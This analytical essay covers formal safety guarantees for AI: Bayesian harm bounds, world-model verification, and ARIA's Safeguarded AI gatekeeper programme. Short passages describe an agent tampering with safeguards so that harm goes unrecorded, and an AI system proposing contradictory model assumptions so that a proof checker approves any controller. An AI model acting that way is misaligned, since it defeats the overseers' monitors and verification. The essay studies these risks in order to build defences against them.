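With δ = 0.01 as before, a monitor that detects 90% of failures and a backup that fails in 1% of cases reduce the bound from 1% to about 0.11%. Most of the remaining 0.11% comes from failures the monitor misses.

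The value of d is again hard to estimate for a capable AI system. A monitor helps only if errors show up in the observations and there is time to respond. Operators may have minutes when a grid begins to behave strangely, but the backup cannot take back a persuasive message or a pathogen design that the system has already released. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) also raises the possibility that an agent might tamper with the safeguards by steering towards unusual situations in which harm happens but the system records that it did not.

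The commenter, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but writes that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" This is mistaken if the guarantee is conditional, because the monitor then checks whether the condition holds. Sokolsky and colleagues' contracts, for example, require an alarm whenever the assumption fails. The commenter's objection to the word "guaranteed" is stronger, because readers may take it to mean that no condition remains. Another commenter on Ammann's post made the same complaint about the name.

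### Bayesian bounds on harm

Bengio and colleagues use many candidate theories of the world instead of a single world model, and evaluate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm under each theory. Developers don't have to define harm formally, but they do need data that carries information about it.

The method gives each theory a prior weight and updates the weights as observations arrive, favouring theories that predicted the observations well. The updated weight P(τ | D) is the posterior probability of theory τ given the data D. For a proposed action, the method selects the cautious theory τ̃ for which the product

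P(τ | D) · P(harm | action, τ, D)

is largest, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the limit. In the following invented example, three theories disagree about an action:

| Theory | Probability of harm | Early posterior | Early product | Later posterior | Later product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0009 | 0.999 | 0.000999 |
| Y | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.0045 | 0.0009 | 0.000045 |
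| Z | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |

Early on, theory Z has the largest product, so the limit is 0.9 and the system would refuse the action, even though the posterior-weighted average of the three predictions is only about 0.014. Later, once the data have greatly lowered Z's posterior, theory X has the largest product and the limit falls to 0.001.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if the observations are independent samples from a fixed source, then after some number of observations the limit is never below the true probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. The cautious theory's posterior is no higher, but its product of posterior and probability of harm is at least as large, so its probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's. They also derive limits for data that are not independent. In general, their limits hold only with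 some probability, and raising that probability loosens the limits.

These results apply only if the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior weight above zero. This is weaker than assuming that one particular model is right, but it is still an assumption about the world, and the probability that it is false takes the place of δ. If the true theory is missing, the weights move towards the candidates whose overall predictions are closest to the truth. Such a candidate could predict everyday events very well and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster, because rare events have little effect on overall accuracy.

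The theorem for independent observations also doesn't specify how many are enough, so users of the method can't tell from it whether they have enough. Calculating the posteriors exactly is usually infeasible, and neural networks can only approximate them. Bengio and colleagues present their limits as a theoretical step towards practical safeguards and list estimating these probabilities among the open problems.

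### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since begun to measure the adequacy of the model continually. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, writes that the assumptions behind existing methods for verifying learning systems "collapse" in open-ended settings. He proposes that the verifier track how well a learned world model matches the environment and restrict the system where the match is poor. In his example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. A verifier that accounted for the amount of data would mark the route as uncertified.

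This addresses the problem of a planner that exploits errors in its model, because such errors are likely to occur where data are scarce. An existing technique, safe policy improvement, applies a similar principle by accepting a new policy only if it is an improvement under every world model consistent with the data. According to Delgrange, this technique needs a lot of data and does not scale to general problems. His paper is a research agenda, and he does not claim to have built the complete system.

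Wang and colleagues similarly conclude from a review that a learned model's accurate predictions do not establish safety on their own, because an error can pass from the model to the planner and then into action. A model may also keep all the information it needs for its task but lose a detail that separates a safe action from a dangerous one.

Official and collaborative reports treat formal guarantees as one safety measure among several. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation programme, states that the most advanced models lack adequate safety guarantees, and leaves open the choice between worst-case and statistical guarantees. More than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), whose planning committee included Bengio, Russell and Tegmark. It adopts defence in depth,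 the use of several layers of protection in case one fails. It places verification under system development and treats monitoring and intervention after release as a separate area. Dalrymple and colleagues had also recommended combining their approach with testing and other methods.

The main remaining disagreement is about feasibility. In the comment attributed to Hatfield-Dodds, the commenter calls the whole agenda "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration, although they had attended the workshop where the position paper was drafted and had been offered co-authorship. Another commenter answered that the paper was less than a year old and that projects funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), among others, should serve as tests. Besides a valid proof, a convincing test would need a world model of some real activity, a useful system that the verifier allows to act,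 and evidence from operation of how often the model is wrong.

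## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme: building and checking world models

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that, like DARPA, funds ambitious research. Since 2024 it has run Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to turn guaranteed safe AI into working tools. The original plan included the kind of test that sceptics had asked for, in which an AI system would manage something like a power grid or a supply chain under a mathematical guarantee. ARIA has since dropped the later stages of that plan, and most of its spending on applications now goes to proving that software is secure.

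### The plan of 2024

David Dalrymple, first author of the position paper that named guaranteed safe AI, was the programme's first director. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis, shares the position paper's doubts about testing and asks for a guarantee of this form instead:

for every C in I, P(the AI system behaves unsafely, starting from C) ≤ p%

Here C is one set of starting conditions where the system will operate, and I is an infinite family of plausible ones. The family I serves as the assumption in a contract, so the p% limit applies only if the real conditions lie inside I.

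ARIA divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection:

- Scaffolding would provide tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. Sceptics say that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world.
- Machine learning, with £18 million for a single non-profit organisation, would train AI systems that provably meet such specifications. Sceptics say that such systems could not compete economically.
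- Applications would put the results to use. Sceptics say that customers would choose ordinary AI anyway.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals on applications, offered £5.4 million for about ten pilot teams and a little over £8 million for two to four teams in a second phase. Its most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using the technology in practice by 2028. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams took part, two of them led from Oxford.

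The call also required that a suitable application be in a field scientists already understood, that the behaviour being modelled not depend too sensitively on the starting state, and that an existing method be available for comparison. These conditions favour fields where a world model has a good chance of being adequate. ARIA did not apply them strictly, since its own examples included weather prediction, a standard case of sensitivity to the starting state.

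### From a model to a certified controller

Dalrymple calls his proposed safeguard a "gatekeeper". For an electricity grid, the intended workflow would run as follows:

1. Engineers and AI tools write a mathematical model of the grid. The tools draft parts of it from scientific papers, spreadsheets, technical drawings and measurements. A version control system records every proposed change, and people review each one.
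2. The people whom the system affects deliberate about which outcomes are unacceptable and how much risk they will tolerate. Experts and AI tools turn the result into a formal specification.
3. An AI system trains a controller that is easy to verify, and searches for a proof that it meets the specification.
4. A small program, itself formally verified, checks the proof. Operators deploy the controller only if the proof passes.
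5. In operation, a monitor compares incoming data with the model, and a backup controller stands ready.

In Dalrymple's example, the specification in the second step requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A household that loses power in a storm does not count if it would have lost power anyway. Afterwards, the grid's operator can observe who lost power but not who would have lost it if the controller had done nothing, so that part of the comparison always comes from the world model.

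The fourth step relies on certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. One type that Dalrymple lists, the barrier certificate, works for the braking vehicle of the first section. Suppose that the vehicle is 10 m from the obstacle when its brakes take hold. Let x be the distance it has covered since then, v its speed and b its deceleration, and consider

B = x + v²/10 − 10

A checker has to confirm only three facts. First, B begins at or below zero if the vehicle starts braking at a speed of 10 m/s or less. Second, B would be above zero if the vehicle reached the obstacle while still moving. Third, B changes at the rate v(1 − b/5) during braking, which is never positive if b is at least 5 m/s². So B stays at or below zero, and the vehicle does not hit the obstacle. The third fact depends on the model's lower limit for braking, which the checker has to accept as given.

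Dalrymple's diagram limits the AI tools that write models and specifications to roughly human ability, because only a human reviewer can catch a false statement about the grid. It allows the tools that search for proofs to be strongly superhuman, since a checker will catch a false proof.

The common modelling language is meant to let teams join separate models. In Dalrymple's example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity. If the epidemic model and the grid model are written in the same language, the epidemic model can supply information about demand that the grid modellers would otherwise have to assume, much as a camera's guarantee discharges a braking controller's assumption.

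### Medicines as an example

One of the pilot projects, SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management), is led by the start-up HASH and deals with the supply of medicines. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in this industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, and is working with industrial partners. ARIA does not list what those models assume, but a simple invented example shows what they would need to assume.

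A hospital uses at most 100 doses of a drug a day, and a delivery takes at most 14 days. If the hospital reorders when its stock falls to 1,400 doses, it never runs out. If a delivery takes 20 days instead, patients may go without for 6 days. In ARIA's general design, experts audit the assumptions beforehand and a monitor compares data with the model afterwards. For this hospital, the work might fall to the following people:

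| Assumption | Who could check it | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is at most 100 doses a day | Pharmacists, from the doses they dispense | Stock runs out early, but the rise is visible the same day |
| Delivery takes at most 14 days | Purchasing staff, from shipment tracking | Stock may run out on day 14 |
| Records match the usable stock | Warehouse staff, by counting and reading temperature logs | The schedule relies on doses that have gone missing or spoiled |
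| Two suppliers fail independently | Purchasing staff, by asking where each buys its ingredients | Both fail at once |
| Staff place the orders on time | Managers, from the order log | The reserve is too small when the order goes out |

A monitor that checked the delivery assumption as written would raise its alarm on day 14, when the last dose might already be gone. It would need an earlier signal, such as a shipment that has not left the factory by day 5. A monitor that reads only the stock records would not detect errors in them. The independence of suppliers is even harder to monitor, because two suppliers that depend on the same ingredient factory may look independent until that factory fails.

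The backup might be an ordering rule with a larger reserve, say 2,000 doses. The hospital could switch to it while stock was high, but not after stock had fallen to 300. The hospital would then have to borrow or ration doses, and the safety argument would have to include those measures.

ARIA's page does not describe any certified schedule in use at a hospital or supplier, or give figures for how often any funded model's assumptions hold. The published outcome of SAILS so far is the preparatory work.

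### Why ARIA changed direction

In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had stopped selecting teams for the main phase of the machine-learning area, which was planned for early 2026 to the end of 2027. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would soon arrive by default, and that he would probably have selected no team. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), HASH's founder, Vilkinsons, adds that fine-tuning models for verification once seemed necessary for using the programme's mathematical toolkit but no longer does.

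In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of applications, in which teams would have built a proof of concept and then a deployable product. The applications area aimed to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The pilot projects could continue to their planned end, and a few might be extended.

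The leadership changed at about the same time. Kathleen Fisher, who had led DARPA's HACMS programme, became ARIA's chief executive in February. By the end of April Dalrymple had become a technical adviser and handed over to Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as normal for an agency that appoints directors for three years, with a possible two-year extension. The programme's page listed Ammann as director in mid-October, but by late November its team list named no director. The page still carried the announcement of her appointment and did not explain the change, so her current role is unclear.

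In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a further reason for the new course. The original thesis rested on the hope that a successful demonstration would persuade rival countries to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. She now thinks they are less likely to agree in time, and aims instead to make society more resilient. The programme has two areas, tooling and applications, and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The first application area is cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA has also opened a rolling call for more teams, offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million each according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

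Two years earlier, in its 2024 call, ARIA had deliberately left out verified software because AI researchers already believed it to be possible and valuable. The call described it as highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper, "in which the world-model is implicit in the specification logic". Funding it now is easy to defend as urgent, since AI is making software vulnerabilities easier to find and exploit. But it means ARIA will learn much less from the projects now starting about whether people can write adequate models of grids, hospitals or supply chains.

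Proofs about software still depend on assumptions about its surroundings. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure, such as power and water systems, whose parts now connect over the internet. Its proof would probably have to assume that the processor works correctly, the secret keys stay secret and the operators configure the firewall properly. ARIA requires applicants to state their threat models and assumptions clearly.

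### Comparison with the defence programmes

Dalrymple and Ammann both cite HACMS as a precedent, and Ammann's description of a certified control system, made up of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, has the same structure as the Collins design for the taxiing aircraft. The programmes compare as follows:

| | HACMS and Assured Autonomy | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the surroundings | Engineers wrote it, or trained it on data, for one vehicle | AI tools draft it and experts review every change |
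| Assumptions | Contracts, a threat model and a list of exclusions | The family I, kept with the specification under version control |
| Proof | Specialists, with automated tools | AI systems search, and a small verified program checks |
| Monitor | Compares the vehicle's state with safe limits, or observations with the proof's assumptions | Compares incoming data with the world model |
| Fallback | Slow down, halt, or hand over to a safety pilot | A backup controller with stronger guarantees and lower performance |
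| Attack by outsiders | Red team in every phase of HACMS | A central red team for the cybersecurity projects |
| Tried in operation | Yes, on research and military vehicles | ARIA reports no case yet |

The largest practical difference is the effort a proof takes. Ammann writes that this effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and that AI tools might change that. Easier proofs do not remove the errors that HACMS's red team found in finished vehicles, such as the wrong braking strength. Ammann recognises this, writing that as verification grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A reviewer of the braking model would have benefited from a tool that showed the case of a loaded truck.

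In the 2024 design, Dalrymple has the backup take over when the verifier can no longer prove the main controller safe, while the monitor detects where the world has departed from the model. But if the model is wrong, the verifier may keep approving the main controller. The backup would then help only if the monitor's alarm also triggered it, as an unsafe position estimate triggers the halt command on the Collins aircraft. Ammann describes the monitor's task as "surfacing" anomalies, which suggests that a person would decide what to do. That person may have days to decide in a hospital but only seconds on a grid.

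### Errors in the model

Dalrymple calls the audited model the "root of trust" for certification. In his design, the model represents uncertainty with both known probabilities and ranges of possibilities. His research questions include how to write proofs that can use approximations with certified error bounds. These bounds limit how far a simple model can differ from a more detailed one, but the gap between the detailed model and the real grid can be found only by measurement.

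The guarantee includes p, the risk under the modelled conditions, but not the probability that the real conditions lie outside I. That probability is the δ that dominated the bound on total risk for guaranteed safe AI. The monitor could provide evidence about δ, since every mismatch it records is a case where the model was wrong. A programme that ran a controller for a year could publish the number of mismatches.

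AI-written models could also contain contradictions. Ammann wants a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, so that every stored theorem is true provided that the checker and its axioms are sound. But if two assumptions in a model contradict each other, an AI system can prove any controller safe, and the checker will accept the proof. Dalrymple told ARIA's interviewer that proofs are much harder for an AI system to cheat on than tests, because they must cover all cases. This is true when the specification is fixed, but a system that can also propose the assumptions can cheat more easily. Reviewers could prevent some of this cheating by requiring an example of a situation in which all the assumptions hold.

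Ammann leaves several questions open, including how far the programme can rely on AI systems to be steerable and reliable, and how people who did not produce a proof can tell that it applies to the system at hand. She suggests that verification of scientific models, such as those of the climate or the economy, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. The programme plans to extend to medical devices, energy and transport as the tools mature, and she has not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027. A team that started then would have less than a year to write a model, certify a controller and observe it in operation before the programme ends.
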